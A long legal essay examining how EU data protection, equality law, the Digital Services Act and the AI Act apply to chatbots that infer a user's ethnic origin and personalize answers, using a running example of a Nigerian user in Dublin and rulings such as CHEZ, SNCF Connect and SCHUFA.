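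There are also reasons to think the activations don't reveal anything. Nobody at the company sees the guess, and the activations have no label until a researcher trains a probe on them. In the experiment with probes, the models almost never named the stereotyped group when users asked what race they were. A changed answer doesn't prove that the model guessed, since it may have responded only to the wording, as OLMo seems to have done with dialect.

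The GDPR's preamble also suggests some limit on what counts as sensitive data. It says photographs shouldn't always be treated as special category data, even though they often show skin colour. In 2019 guidelines on video cameras, the European Data Protection Board wrote that footage of a person in a wheelchair isn't automatically sensitive, but becomes so if someone processes it to deduce sensitive facts. However, the preamble's passage on photographs is mainly about face recognition, and the Board wrote its guidelines before the Lithuanian ruling.

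The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, has developed this narrower view furthest. UK law still has an Article 9 almost identical to the EU's. Under the regulator's guidance, whether an inference counts as special category data depends on how certain it is and what the organisation is trying to do. Many names suggest an ethnicity or religion, but a firm doesn't need an Article 9 exception just to keep a list of customers' names. If it picks out names because they suggest an ethnicity, for example to advertise products to that group, it is processing special category data. A guess alone doesn't count, but it can if the organisation makes it in order to treat people differently.

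This approach deals sensibly with the dentist's diary, but it is hard to reconcile with the Meta ruling, in which the Court held that the company's aim is irrelevant. A company in Dublin must follow the Court, while British courts can take EU rulings made after 2020 into account but don't have to follow them. The two positions may be closer in practice, because the Meta ruling applies only if the data can reveal something sensitive, and a name alone often isn't enough to infer anything sensitive with much confidence.

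Even the British approach would cover much implicit personalization. A company that builds a feature to adapt answers to users' cultural backgrounds is making guesses in order to treat people differently. A model that has learned from web text to adapt its answers in this way, without anyone intending it, is a harder case. At first the company can honestly say that it didn't mean to sort users by ethnicity. That defence becomes much weaker if the company tests its chatbot, finds that Nigerian names change the answers, and leaves the system as it is.

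A better test, at least for chatbots, is whether the guess affects the answer. There is little reason to require Ngozi's explicit consent if her cues lead to activations that change nothing she reads. But if they change her dinner suggestions or the advice about her parents, the company has used information about her ethnic origin, however briefly that information existed. A regulator could look for such changes by comparing matched conversations, as researchers do, and probes could help show whether the model was responding to an inferred ethnicity or only to the topic.

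None of the Court's cases described here involved a language model, so this is a proposal, not settled law. Given the Court's broad wording, I expect Article 9 to cover a strong set of cues that demonstrably changes the answer.

### If almost everything is sensitive

The American privacy scholar Daniel Solove thinks that problems like the dentist's diary have no good solution as long as the law divides data into sensitive and ordinary. In *Data Is What Data Does* (2024), he argues that algorithms can infer sensitive facts from so much ordinary information that counting inferences would make nearly all personal data sensitive. If lawmakers leave inferences out, companies can deduce what they aren't allowed to ask. Solove would instead base the law on how companies use data and on the harm and risk that result.

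Lawyers who advise companies raised a similar worry in a LexBlog commentary after the Lithuanian ruling. They found it unclear where to draw the line between ordinary and sensitive data. A published donation, for example, could indirectly reveal someone's politics or religion.

Ngozi's requests show the appeal of Solove's approach. Article 9 applies in the same way whether a guess about her origin leads to egusi soup or to a credit card with a worse interest rate. A law based on harm would treat the credit card as much more serious than the soup.

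But she would have trouble using such a law, because to show harm she would need to know which cards the chatbot recommended to Emma, and she can't see that. A stored label can also outlast the purpose the company created it for. The company might use it for recipe suggestions this year and financial advice next year, or a hacker might steal it. A rule that applies when the company makes or stores the guess protects her before any of this happens.

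Paul Quinn and Gianclaudio Malgieri suggest a compromise in *The Difficulty of Defining Sensitive Data* (2021). They would give more weight to the purpose of the processing, but would also cover data from which someone could foreseeably infer sensitive facts, whatever the purpose. The dentist could then keep her diary, and a company that stored "Nigerian" couldn't avoid Article 9 by describing its purpose as "better recipes". Solove's objection is strongest against applying Article 9 to every passing cue, and much weaker against applying it to stored labels, which a company can choose not to create.

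### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025. A draft that leaked earlier that month would have limited Article 9 to data that directly reveal a sensitive fact, undoing most of the Lithuanian ruling. The Commission dropped this change before it published the proposal.

Two other changes remained. A new Article 88c would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI systems, as ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* explains. A new exception in Article 9 would cover sensitive data that end up in AI training sets.

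According to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, the EU's data protection authorities saw no need for the article on legitimate interests and wanted a clearer limit on the exception for sensitive data. In comments to the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, Latvia objected that an exception for a single technology would undermine the GDPR's principle of treating all technologies alike. In April 2026, the member states' draft rejected Article 88c altogether, as Agence Europe reported in *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*, but the rejection didn't last long.

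By 21 May, a new draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), had restored legitimate interests, at least in its preamble. It also set out who could use the exception for sensitive data. The data must be "incidental and residual", meaning that the company didn't need them and took steps to avoid them. A company that finds such data must erase them or, if that would mean rebuilding the model, prevent the system from using them to produce outputs or disclosing them to others.

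Under the May draft, the exception should not cover special category data "collected through prompts" while an AI system is in use. A developer could therefore rely on it for a web page about somebody's religion that accidentally ended up in the training data, but not for what Ngozi types into the chatbot. Even without that limit, the exception would fit personalization badly, because a company that uses her origin to choose her answers isn't processing it incidentally.

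The member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The article on legitimate interests is now Article 88bis. According to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), it would let companies develop and operate AI on that ground without asking for consent, while people would keep their right to object. Training data could still include sensitive data only incidentally, and companies would have to delete any they found.

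Commentators disagree about how much Article 88bis would change. Cornelißen thinks companies would still have to weigh their interests against people's rights, because this is part of the existing ground in Article 6. noyb, the privacy group that Schrems founded, argues in *AI* (2026) that the law would assume the companies' interests prevail, and that the safeguards mentioned in the article already apply. The May draft's preamble supports Cornelißen's reading by excluding cases in which a person's rights override the company's interests, but a preamble has less force than an article.

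This disagreement matters less for Ngozi's ethnic origin, because legitimate interests are a ground under Article 6 and the company would still need an exception under Article 9. The change could matter more for her other data, such as her taste in films, and for cues too weak to reveal her origin. Companies would then have an incentive to argue that their systems respond to "interests" or "cooking habits" rather than to ethnicity.

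Critics who want looser rules are also dissatisfied. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, objected that an earlier version of the Council's text cut back the changes to the law itself and left more to regulators, whose broad readings had made reform necessary. But the broad reading on inferences comes from the Court, so regulators couldn't abandon it. Lawmakers would have to change Article 9 itself, as the leaked draft would have done.

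*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. Germany had wanted the Commission to assess the effects of the changes first. The European Parliament can't start negotiating the final text with the Council and the Commission until it settles its own position, which it expects to do in February 2027.

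## The French railway's "Mr or Ms" box: can an interest in personalization justify it?

Article 9 doesn't apply to all personalization. A phone set to English (Ireland), a liking for spicy stews or a habit of mentioning one's parents reveals little about ethnic origin. A company that adapts answers to such cues usually doesn't need explicit consent, but it still needs a legal ground under Article 6 of the GDPR. It will most likely claim contract or legitimate interests. The EU's Court of Justice examined both grounds in January 2025, in a case about buying train tickets.

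### The box on the ticket form

SNCF Connect, which sells French rail tickets online, required customers to tick "Monsieur" or "Madame" and used the title to address them in its messages. Mousse, a French association, complained to the CNIL, France's data protection regulator. The CNIL rejected the complaint in 2021, reasoning that the title was necessary for the contract because addressing customers this way followed accepted custom. Mousse sued, and France's highest administrative court referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). The judgment is *Mousse contre Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL), SNCF Connect* (CJEU, 2025), case number C-394/23.

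Under the Court's test, a contract justifies processing data only if the processing is objectively indispensable to an integral part of the service. The company has to show why, without the data, it couldn't deliver the main thing the customer is paying for. It isn't enough that the data are useful or that the contract mentions them.

The Court agreed that a railway has to write to its passengers, for example to send tickets or announce changes, and that it may want to do so politely. But it can be polite without knowing anyone's gender. Generic greetings would be a "workable and less intrusive solution", according to the Court's press release, *GDPR and rail transport* (CJEU, 2025). SNCF Connect apparently used such greetings already. A passenger who ticked the wrong box could also still have travelled.

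The company also pointed out that some night trains have carriages reserved for one gender. The Court replied that the company could limit the "Mr or Ms" question to passengers who wanted to travel on night trains.

Ngozi's contract with a chatbot company is for answers to her questions. The contract covers processing her request for a dinner suggestion, because the company can't answer the request otherwise. A stored profile of her tastes is much harder to justify this way, because the company can suggest a dinner without it. The company does need her location to answer a question about notice periods, but that doesn't justify using it for every other request.

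### The three conditions for legitimate interests

SNCF Connect could also try to rely on its legitimate interests. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) finalized its guidance on this legal basis in November 2026, in *Guidelines 1/2024 on processing of personal data based on Article 6(1)(f) GDPR* (EDPB, 2026). A company must meet three conditions, and should check and document them before it starts processing the data.

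1. The company or a third party pursues a legitimate interest, which must be lawful, clearly stated and real.
2. The processing is necessary. It fails this condition if the company could reasonably achieve the same thing just as effectively in a way that restricts people's rights less.
3. The person's interests, rights and freedoms don't override the company's interest.

The first condition is fairly easy to meet because the Court accepts a wide range of interests, including marketing. But a company must tell people which interest it is pursuing when it collects their data, and the Court couldn't determine from the file whether SNCF Connect had done so.

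On necessity, the Court thought customers' first names and surnames were probably enough to personalize a message. SNCF Connect and the French government argued that national customs should count, partly to preserve the cultural diversity mentioned in the GDPR's preamble. The Court answered that necessity under Article 6 isn't measured by custom, and that generic greetings wouldn't harm diversity.

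A chatbot company might likewise argue that it adapts answers to respect users' cultures. The Court's first reply would still apply, but the second is less convincing for a chatbot, because "Hello" suits nearly everyone and standard answers may not. Kantharuban and colleagues, for example, found that default recommendations suited White users best. Using names is also less harmless here than on a train ticket. A company learns nothing new about Ngozi by greeting her by name, but if it uses her name to decide which dinner to recommend, it is guessing her origin.

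To weigh the railway's interest against its customers' rights, the Court considered what people reasonably expect, how extensive the processing is and how it affects them. Someone buying a train ticket doesn't expect the railway to process data about her gender identity, especially if the only purpose is marketing. Marketing also can't outweigh a risk to fundamental rights, such as a risk of discrimination. The Court left the French judges to decide whether Mousse had shown such a risk.

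PPC Land's *EDPB's damning digest* describes a collection of regulators' decisions in which most of the companies failed at the balancing stage.

The CNIL had argued that customers who disliked the box could use their GDPR right to object afterwards. The Court disagreed, because that right applies only to processing that is already lawful. A chatbot company therefore can't defend unnecessary personalization by pointing out that users may object to it. An off switch that goes beyond what the law requires might still help when the company's interests are weighed against users', because the EDPB counts additional measures that limit the effect on people.

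### Dinner and the job offer

The table applies the three conditions to cues outside Article 9. In the last row, the system has labelled Ngozi "family-oriented" because she often mentions her parents.

| Cue | Change to the answer | Would something less intrusive work as well? | Would she expect it? | Likely result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phone set to English (Ireland) | Ingredients from Irish shops | Probably not | Yes | Lawful |
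| She said last week that she likes spicy stews | A spicy stew for dinner | Probably not | Yes, if she knows about the memory | Lawful |
| Phone set to English (Ireland) | Irish employment law in the advice about the job | Probably not | Yes | Lawful |
| Inferred label "family-oriented" | More weight to her parents' wishes | Yes, asking her | Probably not | Unlawful |

The dinner suggestions pass because the data closely fit the purpose and a bad guess does little harm. A stored label such as "probably West African" would fail the necessity test because her stated taste is enough to choose the suggestions.

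The label is a poor basis for advice about the job. People mention their parents because they admire them, live with them or are arguing with them. Asking "How much do your parents' wishes matter to you here?" would give the chatbot better information, and Ngozi would know how it was using her answer.

Asking isn't always less intrusive, though. SNCF Connect asked its customers, but they had to answer, and the question was about their identity. A compulsory "What is your ethnic background?" would have the same problems and would also fall under Article 9. An optional question to Ngozi about the decision at hand avoids these problems. People will also tolerate only so many questions. A chatbot that asked three before suggesting a stew would be a worse product, and the law requires a less intrusive alternative only if it works just as well.

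### Whose interest counts

A company can't rely on Ngozi's own interest in answers that suit her. The GDPR's legitimate-interests ground covers only the interests of the company or a third party, and the regulation's definition of a third party excludes the person whose data the company processes. The company therefore has to name an interest of its own, such as offering a service that people want to keep paying for.

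The user's benefit can still count in the balancing test. Wery (2026), in *Intérêt légitime et RGPD*, notes that the EDPB's final guidelines include positive effects in that test and recognise commercial interests more readily than the draft did. He adds that regulators shouldn't replace a company's judgement with their own if the company acted reasonably. Wang and colleagues' survey of what users want suggests that this argument supports personalizing dinner ideas much more than personalizing by race.

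A company's interest can also conflict with the user's. Suppose the chatbot company earns commissions on credit cards, and the card with the worst interest rate pays the highest commission. "Helpful recommendations" would then describe only part of the company's interest. The first condition requires the company to state the commission openly, and once it does, it is harder to argue that the balance favours putting that card at the top of Ngozi's list.

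### Rights over a profile

Using Ngozi's data to predict her tastes or values is profiling. The company must tell her its purposes, its legal ground and, if it relies on legitimate interests, what those interests are. She can object to the profiling for reasons specific to her situation, for example because she is estranged from her parents and finds the advice painful. The company must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds that override her rights. If the profiling is for direct marketing, she doesn't have to give a reason, and the company must always stop.

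She also has a right to a copy of her personal data, including labels the company has inferred, such as "family-oriented". She can have a wrong label corrected, and sometimes erased. Her right to move data to a competing service covers only data she provided herself.

These rights work best for stored labels, because if the company doesn't save a guess, it has nothing to copy or correct. Even a complete list of labels wouldn't show Ngozi which answers they changed. Many people also don't know there is anything to ask for, as was the case for most participants in Wang and colleagues' field study.

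### When a score is a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR sets stricter rules for decisions that rest solely on automated processing, including profiling, and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Such decisions are unlawful unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. If they use special category data, the company needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

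The Court first interpreted Article 22 in *OQ v Land Hessen* (CJEU, 2023), case C-634/21, known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sends the scores to lenders. According to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, a consumer who was refused credit because of a score asked the agency to explain how the score worked and to erase the data.

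The Court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract, as Michalsons quotes the ruling. This applies even though the lender is the one who refuses the loan. Otherwise, the agency could say that it made no decision, and the lender could say that it didn't know how the agency calculated the score.

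Article 22 applies even if the person hasn't complained. EDPB (2025), draft guidelines on online platforms, quotes the Court's description of the article as a "prohibition in principle". The draft also repeats older guidance that a company can't avoid the article by having an employee approve every result if the employee has no real influence over it.

A chatbot's reply is clearly automated, since nobody at the company reads it before Ngozi does. Whether Article 22 applies depends mostly on the reply's effect. A suggestion of egusi soup meets none of the criteria in the older guidance, which are that a decision could significantly affect someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, that it has lasting consequences or that, at worst, it excludes people or discriminates against them.

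Advice about the job comes closer to being a decision under Article 22, because it might influence an important choice. But Ngozi can weigh it against what her friends say and then ignore it. The consumer in SCHUFA didn't have that option, because the lender acted on the score. Similarly, the list of credit cards could cost Ngozi money by leaving out a good card, but she can still find that card elsewhere. Most chatbot replies are therefore probably not decisions under Article 22.

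Article 22 probably does apply when a chatbot controls access to something, such as when a lender's chatbot turns Ngozi away because it has estimated her income from her messages, or when a letting agency's chatbot is the only way to see its flats and hides some of them from her. It would also apply if a general chatbot passed an estimate of her reliability to lenders who nearly always followed it.

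According to the final version of *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (EDPB, 2026), showing someone particular content through a recommender system could also be a decision under Article 22, notably if the consequences are serious. Businesses had objected to applying Article 22 to recommendations and adverts. The EDPB kept the point but, as it explains in its consultation report (EDPB, 2026), added a footnote about the breadth of its reading and clarified that not all recommender systems pose risks.

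### Adverts based on sensitive profiles

Article 26(3) of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services, bans platforms from showing people adverts based on profiling that uses special category data. Pinsent Masons' *'Rigid' guidelines impact online platform advertising* emphasises that users can't consent to such adverts. The EDPB confirms that the ban applies even if the company has satisfied both Article 6 and Article 9 of the GDPR.

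The ban covers inferences. Mondaq reports that one of the EDPB's examples is an advert based on religious beliefs that a platform has inferred from purchases of certain foods. A social network would break the rule if it inferred from Ngozi's groceries that she was Igbo and showed her adverts for egusi paste on that basis, even if she had ticked a box agreeing to it. An advert that appeared because she was reading an egusi recipe would be different, since it wouldn't need a profile of her.

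It is less clear whether the ban covers adverts inside a chatbot. The DSA defines an online platform as a service that stores information for its users and disseminates it to the public, and a conversation that only Ngozi can see doesn't fit that description well. If the ban doesn't apply, a chatbot company could show her the same advert with her explicit consent. It would be odd for the law to be more lenient for chatbots, given how much people tell them about their lives.

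A complaint against the social network X shows how the ban might be applied. Nine civil society groups filed it in July 2025, relying on research by one of them, AI Forensics. They allege in CDT Europe's *Joint Statement against X's Sensitive Ads Targeting* (2025) that major brands and public and financial institutions targeted adverts using what appear to be special categories of data. CADE's *Civil society groups file DSA complaint against X* lists political opinions, sexual orientation, religious beliefs and health conditions among these categories, and names Shein, TotalEnergies and McDonald's among the advertisers.

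The groups took the complaint to the European Commission and the French media regulator, according to Reuters' *X hit by complaints to EU over user data and targeted advertising* (2025). In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million under the DSA over other issues: its blue checkmarks, its public repository of adverts and its restrictions on researchers' access to data. X had 90 working days to fix the problems with the repository and researchers' access, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. AI Forensics had found its evidence in that repository, and there is no comparable public record of what chatbots tell different users.

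## The Bulgarian electricity meters: ethnic origin and culture in EU equality law

A chatbot company could break the Race Equality Directive by giving Ngozi a worse answer because of her ethnic origin, even if she had ticked a box allowing the company to use that information. The EU's Court of Justice explained much of the directive in a case about electricity meters that were mounted too high for customers to read.

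### Meters on pylons

Anelia Nikolova ran a grocer's shop in Gizdova mahala, a mainly Roma district of the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa. In 1999 and 2000, the electricity company CHEZ put all the district's meters on concrete pylons, six to seven metres above the ground. In other districts it put them at 1.70 metres, usually on the customer's property. CHEZ said it wanted to stop people tampering with meters and connecting to the grid illegally. Customers who wanted to check a reading could ask in writing for a vehicle with a lifting platform, or pay for a second meter.

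In 2008, Nikolova complained to Bulgaria's anti-discrimination commission because she thought CHEZ was overcharging her. The commission first found indirect discrimination. After a court annulled that decision, the commission found direct discrimination. CHEZ appealed to a court in Sofia, which referred ten questions to the Court of Justice. The Court of Justice answered them in *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria AD v Komisia za zashtita ot diskriminatsia* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2015), case C-83/14.

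The Sofia court believed that Nikolova had described herself as Roma, but she told the Court of Justice that she was ethnically Bulgarian. The Court held that she could still complain. The directive bans discrimination "on grounds of" racial or ethnic origin, and only a few of its language versions refer to the victim's own origin. The Court had already ruled in *Coleman* (C-303/06, 2008) that an employer can discriminate against a mother because of her son's disability. By the same reasoning, the directive protects anyone who suffers a disadvantage on one of its grounds, whether or not they belong to the group. Otherwise, two neighbours with equally unreadable meters would have different rights, and a judge would have to investigate their ancestry to decide which could sue.

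### Direct or indirect?

Under the Court's test, the high meters were direct discrimination if CHEZ had introduced or kept them at least partly for reasons relating to the ethnic origin of most of the district's inhabitants. Several facts suggested that it had. CHEZ used high meters only in Roma districts, had said in other cases that Roma were mainly responsible for the tampering, and offered no proof when the Sofia court asked for it. If such facts create a presumption of discrimination, the company has to prove that its reasons had nothing to do with ethnicity.

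Even if CHEZ had chosen districts by the amount of tampering, the practice could be indirect discrimination because it affected Roma people far more than others. Indirect discrimination doesn't require intent or an especially serious disadvantage.

A company can justify indirect discrimination. The Court accepted that preventing fraud and accidents was a legitimate aim and that high meters probably helped. But CHEZ had to prove that tampering had happened and was still a major risk; calling it "common knowledge" wasn't enough. It also had to prove that no less restrictive measure would work. Even then, the harm might be out of proportion, since most residents had done nothing wrong. The Court left the decision to the Sofia judges but made fairly clear that it expected CHEZ to fail.

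CHEZ settled first, agreeing with a Bulgarian legal organisation to move the meters to an acceptable height, according to *Nikolova v CEZ Electricity* (Justice Initiative). Nikolova's lawyer reported for EU Law Analysis (2015) that another supplier, EVN, had returned the meters in a mainly Roma district to a normal height years earlier, and that its customers there paid 95% of their charges.

The directive has no general defence of this kind for direct discrimination. It makes exceptions only for genuine requirements of a job and for measures that compensate for disadvantages linked to ethnic origin. Whether the discrimination counts as direct would therefore matter a great deal to a chatbot company that wanted to defend its personalization as useful.

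### Is a chatbot covered?

The directive covers employment, education, social protection, healthcare, and "goods and services which are available to the public", including housing. CHEZ argued that the directive didn't apply to where meters are placed, because no EU rule dealt with that. The Court replied that the directive's scope shouldn't be read narrowly, and that a meter is an inseparable part of supplying electricity.

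A chatbot that anyone can sign up for fits this wording well. EU law normally treats something as a service if somebody pays for it, but the payer doesn't have to be the user. In *Papasavvas* (C-291/13, 2014), the Court held that a free news website funded by adverts can be a service under EU rules on e-commerce. A free chatbot with adverts should qualify too, and one offered to attract paying subscribers probably should as well.

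The EU's 2004 directive on sex discrimination in goods and services expressly excludes the content of media and advertising, but the Race Equality Directive has no such exclusion. This weakens an objection a company might raise, that its answers are content, like a newspaper's articles, and not a service.

The answer must also amount to less favourable treatment. Bulgarian law required harm to a "right or legitimate interest", which the Court rejected as too narrow. Ngozi therefore wouldn't have to show that she had a right to hear about a particular credit card. An insult can also count as less favourable treatment. The Court called the high meters offensive and stigmatising because they suggested that everyone in the district was a potential thief.

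A different answer alone does not establish discrimination. A court would compare it with what the chatbot told, or would have told, someone in a comparable situation. In the meter case, the people in a comparable situation were all customers of the same supplier in the same urban area. Two users who ask the same chatbot for a credit card are probably comparable if their finances are similar.

### When culture counts as ethnic origin

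In the meter case, the Court listed features that mark an ethnic group, such as language, religion and culture, but it didn't say how many a group must have. Two Danish disputes have since tested what counts as ethnic origin.

In the first case, Ismar Huskic and his partner applied for a loan to buy a used car. Both were Danish citizens, but his driving licence gave Bosnia and Herzegovina as his country of birth. The lender asked him, but not her, for extra proof of identity. In *Jyske Finans A/S v Ligebehandlingsnævnet* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2017, Case C-668/15), the Court found neither direct nor indirect discrimination on grounds of ethnic origin. It reasoned that country of birth is at most one of several factors in ethnic origin, and that one can't presume a country has only one ethnic group. The Court also held that indirect discrimination requires a disadvantage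 for people of a particular ethnic origin, and the lender's rule applied to everyone born outside the EU and a few neighbouring countries.

A chatbot company could use this reasoning to defend the label "Nigerian", since Nigeria has hundreds of ethnic groups. It might think the label "African" is even safer. That would be a strange result, because the company would gain protection by lumping more people together.

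The second dispute, C-417/23, weakened this defence. Danish law requires plans to reduce public family housing in certain poor neighbourhoods if, for five years, more than half of the residents have been "immigrants from non-Western countries and their descendants". Tenants in Slagelse and Copenhagen challenged the loss of their homes. The Court's adviser, Advocate General Ćapeta, considered the law direct discrimination, according to the press release *Opinion of the Advocate General in the case C-417/23* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025).

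The judges were more cautious. *Prohibition of discrimination* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025) explains that they repeated that neither nationality nor country of birth is enough on its own to establish ethnic origin. But a criterion can be inseparably linked to ethnic origin even if it covers several ethnic groups, and the documents behind a law can help to show that link. Indirect discrimination can also disadvantage more than one group. The Court left it to the Danish judges to apply these rules. EU Law Analysis (2026) called the ruling's treatment of ethnic origin a step forward "but not quite there yet".

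On 23 November 2026, Denmark's Supreme Court ruled against the tenants in a separate case about 91 leases in Nøjsomhed, a neighbourhood of Helsingør, as Reuters reported in *Danish court backs 'ghetto law' evictions, hard line stance on immigration* (The Jerusalem Post). The judges considered "non-Western" a neutral criterion and found no evidence that particular ethnic groups were at a disadvantage. The tenants' lawyer objected that the judges had looked more at the law's wording than at how it worked in practice. The Slagelse and Copenhagen disputes apparently still await a decision.

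According to Larsen (2026), in *Almen Modstand*, the Danish judges also noted that the housing association had no information about its tenants' nationality or ethnicity. A chatbot company could say the same about its users if it stored no ethnicity labels. This isn't a strong defence under the Court of Justice's approach, because CHEZ could raise the meters of a whole Roma district without knowing which customers were Roma. Courts in Ireland must follow the Court of Justice's interpretation but not the Danish ruling.

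These cases make it reasonably clear that neither a taste for egusi soup nor a belief that parents' wishes come first is an ethnic origin. A system that suggests stews to everyone who likes them is therefore using a taste. But an Igbo first name, a West African idiom, Nigerian cooking and an assumption about family duty together cover several of the features on the Court's list. A system that combines them to treat Ngozi as a member of a group is very likely using ethnic origin, even if it labels the group "West African culture".

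Ireland also goes further than the directive, which sets only a minimum. The Irish Equal Status Acts cover nationality and national origin as well as ethnic origin. In Dublin, Ngozi could therefore challenge worse treatment based on the label "Nigerian" without proving that the label refers to an ethnic group.

### Interests and proxies

Companies can avoid ethnic labels by grouping people according to their assumed interests. A company might say that it has classified Ngozi as interested in West African culture, not as West African, much as Facebook described its former "ethnic affinity" audiences for advertisers. In *Affinity Profiling and Discrimination by Association in Online Behavioural Advertising* (2020), the Oxford legal scholar Sandra Wachter applies the reasoning from *Coleman* and the meter case to this practice. She argues that if a company treats people worse because it associates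 them with a protected group, it does not matter whether they belong to that group. They can then complain without revealing their ethnicity, and so can people whom the company has misclassified.

The argument is persuasive when an interest is a proxy for an ethnic group, but less so when many groups share the interest, such as a taste for spicy food. The association was with a child in *Coleman* and with a neighbourhood in the meter case, and neither ruling means that every shared hobby links a person to an ethnic group. Wachter also recognises that claims are hard to prove because companies keep their profiling secret.

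Lawyers usually treat biased algorithms as indirect discrimination, which companies can try to justify. In *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023), Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth argue that some of them discriminate directly, because a criterion can match a protected trait so closely that using it amounts to using the trait. In a British case from 1990, a council offered free swimming to people of pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. The judges found direct sex discrimination, although the council had meant to help pensioners. Similarly, a machine-learning system could find a combination of features that stands in for ethnicity without anyone having planned it.

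But a chatbot's cues rarely match ethnicity so exactly. The experiment with probes showed that a few stereotyped topics can be enough to make a model classify a user as Asian. The meter case allows a looser match, since the district was mainly, but not entirely, Roma. However, the Court in that case looked for the company's reasons, and a model has no reasons in the ordinary sense.

One solution is to test what the answer depends on. Researchers can change the model's internal guess about the user's ethnicity while leaving the message the same. If a worse credit card then moves to the top of the list, ethnicity has determined the result much as it would in a human decision. If the card moves only when the wording changes, indirect discrimination is the better description. The steering experiments on open models already work roughly this way.

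### Dinner, the job and the credit card

Suggesting egusi soup instead of pasta bake is probably lawful under the directive, because the suggestion is different but no worse. A chatbot that gave Emma five careful recipes and Ngozi one vague one would treat Ngozi less favourably, and the company couldn't excuse this by saying that recipes are a minor matter.

The advice about the job is harder to classify, and Ngozi's claim would be arguable but could fail. If the chatbot tells Emma about salaries and career prospects but tells Ngozi mainly about her parents' feelings, Ngozi gets less help with the decision. The chatbot also assumes she is deferential because of her origin, and in the meter case the Court treated signs of ethnic stereotyping as evidence. But a judge would have to decide that Ngozi's advice was worse than Emma's, and some people would prefer Ngozi's.

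Credit cards are the clearest case, since a higher interest rate is worse for almost anyone who borrows. If Ngozi's ethnic origin determined the order of the list, the company couldn't defend that order by showing that Nigerian users often choose the card with the higher rate. Adding areas with Nigerian shops to a list of neighbourhoods gives Ngozi more choice, as long as the list doesn't drop other suitable areas.

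The company could be liable even if the model never guessed anyone's ethnicity. Suppose the model puts the worse card first for everyone who mentions a certain dish. If the dish is as closely tied to a small ethnic group as in the earlier example, members of the group are 16 times as likely as other users to see that card first. This looks like indirect discrimination, and it is hard to think of a legitimate aim that requires choosing credit cards based on the dishes users mention. Users outside the group who mention the dish could complain too, as Nikolova did.

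Evidence would be Ngozi's main problem, because she can't see Emma's list. She would need only enough facts to create a presumption of discrimination, and matched tests on many accounts could supply them. The company would then have to prove there was no discrimination, which would be difficult if it couldn't explain why its model had produced that order. Refusing to disclose information could also count against it.

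Suppose the chatbot guesses wrong. Emma learned to cook jollof rice and to write "I'm coming" from a Nigerian flatmate, so the chatbot takes her for Nigerian and puts the worse card first. Her position differs slightly from Nikolova's, because CHEZ treated the whole district alike and never mistook Nikolova for Roma. The Court's reasoning still covers Emma, since ethnic origin is the ground for the treatment. Irish law removes any doubt by including characteristics that someone imputes to a person. If the chatbot only suggests egusi soup, though, Emma has no better claim than Ngozi would.

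## The EU AI Act: the ban on sorting people by biometrics, and what it leaves out

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, applies earlier than equality law, which covers cases where a company has already treated someone worse. The Act sets rules for AI systems according to their purpose and bans a few kinds altogether. Article 5(1)(g) bans systems that infer people's race from biometric data such as faces and voices. This ban will almost never stop a chatbot from guessing Ngozi's background, because the chatbot would be guessing from what she types, not from her face or voice.

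### The ban, word by word

Article 5(1)(g) has applied since 2 February 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) divide it into five conditions, all of which must be met:

1. Someone puts an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service for this specific purpose, or uses it.
2. It is a biometric categorisation system, meaning that its purpose is to assign people to categories on the basis of their biometric data.
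3. It categorises people individually, not as a crowd.
4. It does so based on their biometric data.
5. The aim is to work out their race, their political, religious or philosophical views, whether they belong to a trade union, or their sexual orientation or sex life.

The Act defines biometric data as personal data that a technical process extracts from someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Recital 30, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists faces and fingerprints as examples. The definition is broader than the GDPR's because the data don't have to be precise enough to identify anyone. A recording that reveals only that the speaker has a West African accent could therefore count as biometric data.

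The European Commission takes behavioural biometrics to mean movements, gestures and motor skills, such as how someone walks, speaks or presses keys. In its guidelines, it gives the example of a system that infers emotions from written text, and concludes that the system doesn't use biometric data. *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) repeat the example and add stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, to it. The best argument for including text is the word "behavioural", since writing is a kind of behaviour and a habit such as "I'm coming" can be distinctive. Stylometry can sometimes identify an anonymous author.

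Both versions of the example are about the tone of an article, not the ethnicity of its author. That shouldn't matter, since whether data are biometric depends on where they come from, not on what a system infers from them. The guidelines don't bind the Court of Justice, which has read the GDPR's rules on sensitive data broadly. But the Court would have a reason to be more careful here, because Article 5(1)(g), unlike the GDPR's rules, has no exception for consent. If ordinary text were biometric, Ngozi couldn't choose to use a chatbot designed to infer her race from her messages.

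### Accent, typing rhythm and photographs

Voice modes and picture uploads are harder cases. The table assumes a company has built its system to make the guess, and that no exception applies.

| What the system uses | Biometric data? | It infers race ("Black") | It infers ethnic origin ("Igbo") |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typed words | No | Not banned | Not high-risk for this reason |
| Accent in a recording | Yes | Banned | High-risk |
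| Timing of keystrokes | Yes | Banned | High-risk |
| A face in a photograph | Yes | Banned | High-risk |
| A headwrap in a photograph | No | Not banned | Not high-risk for this reason |

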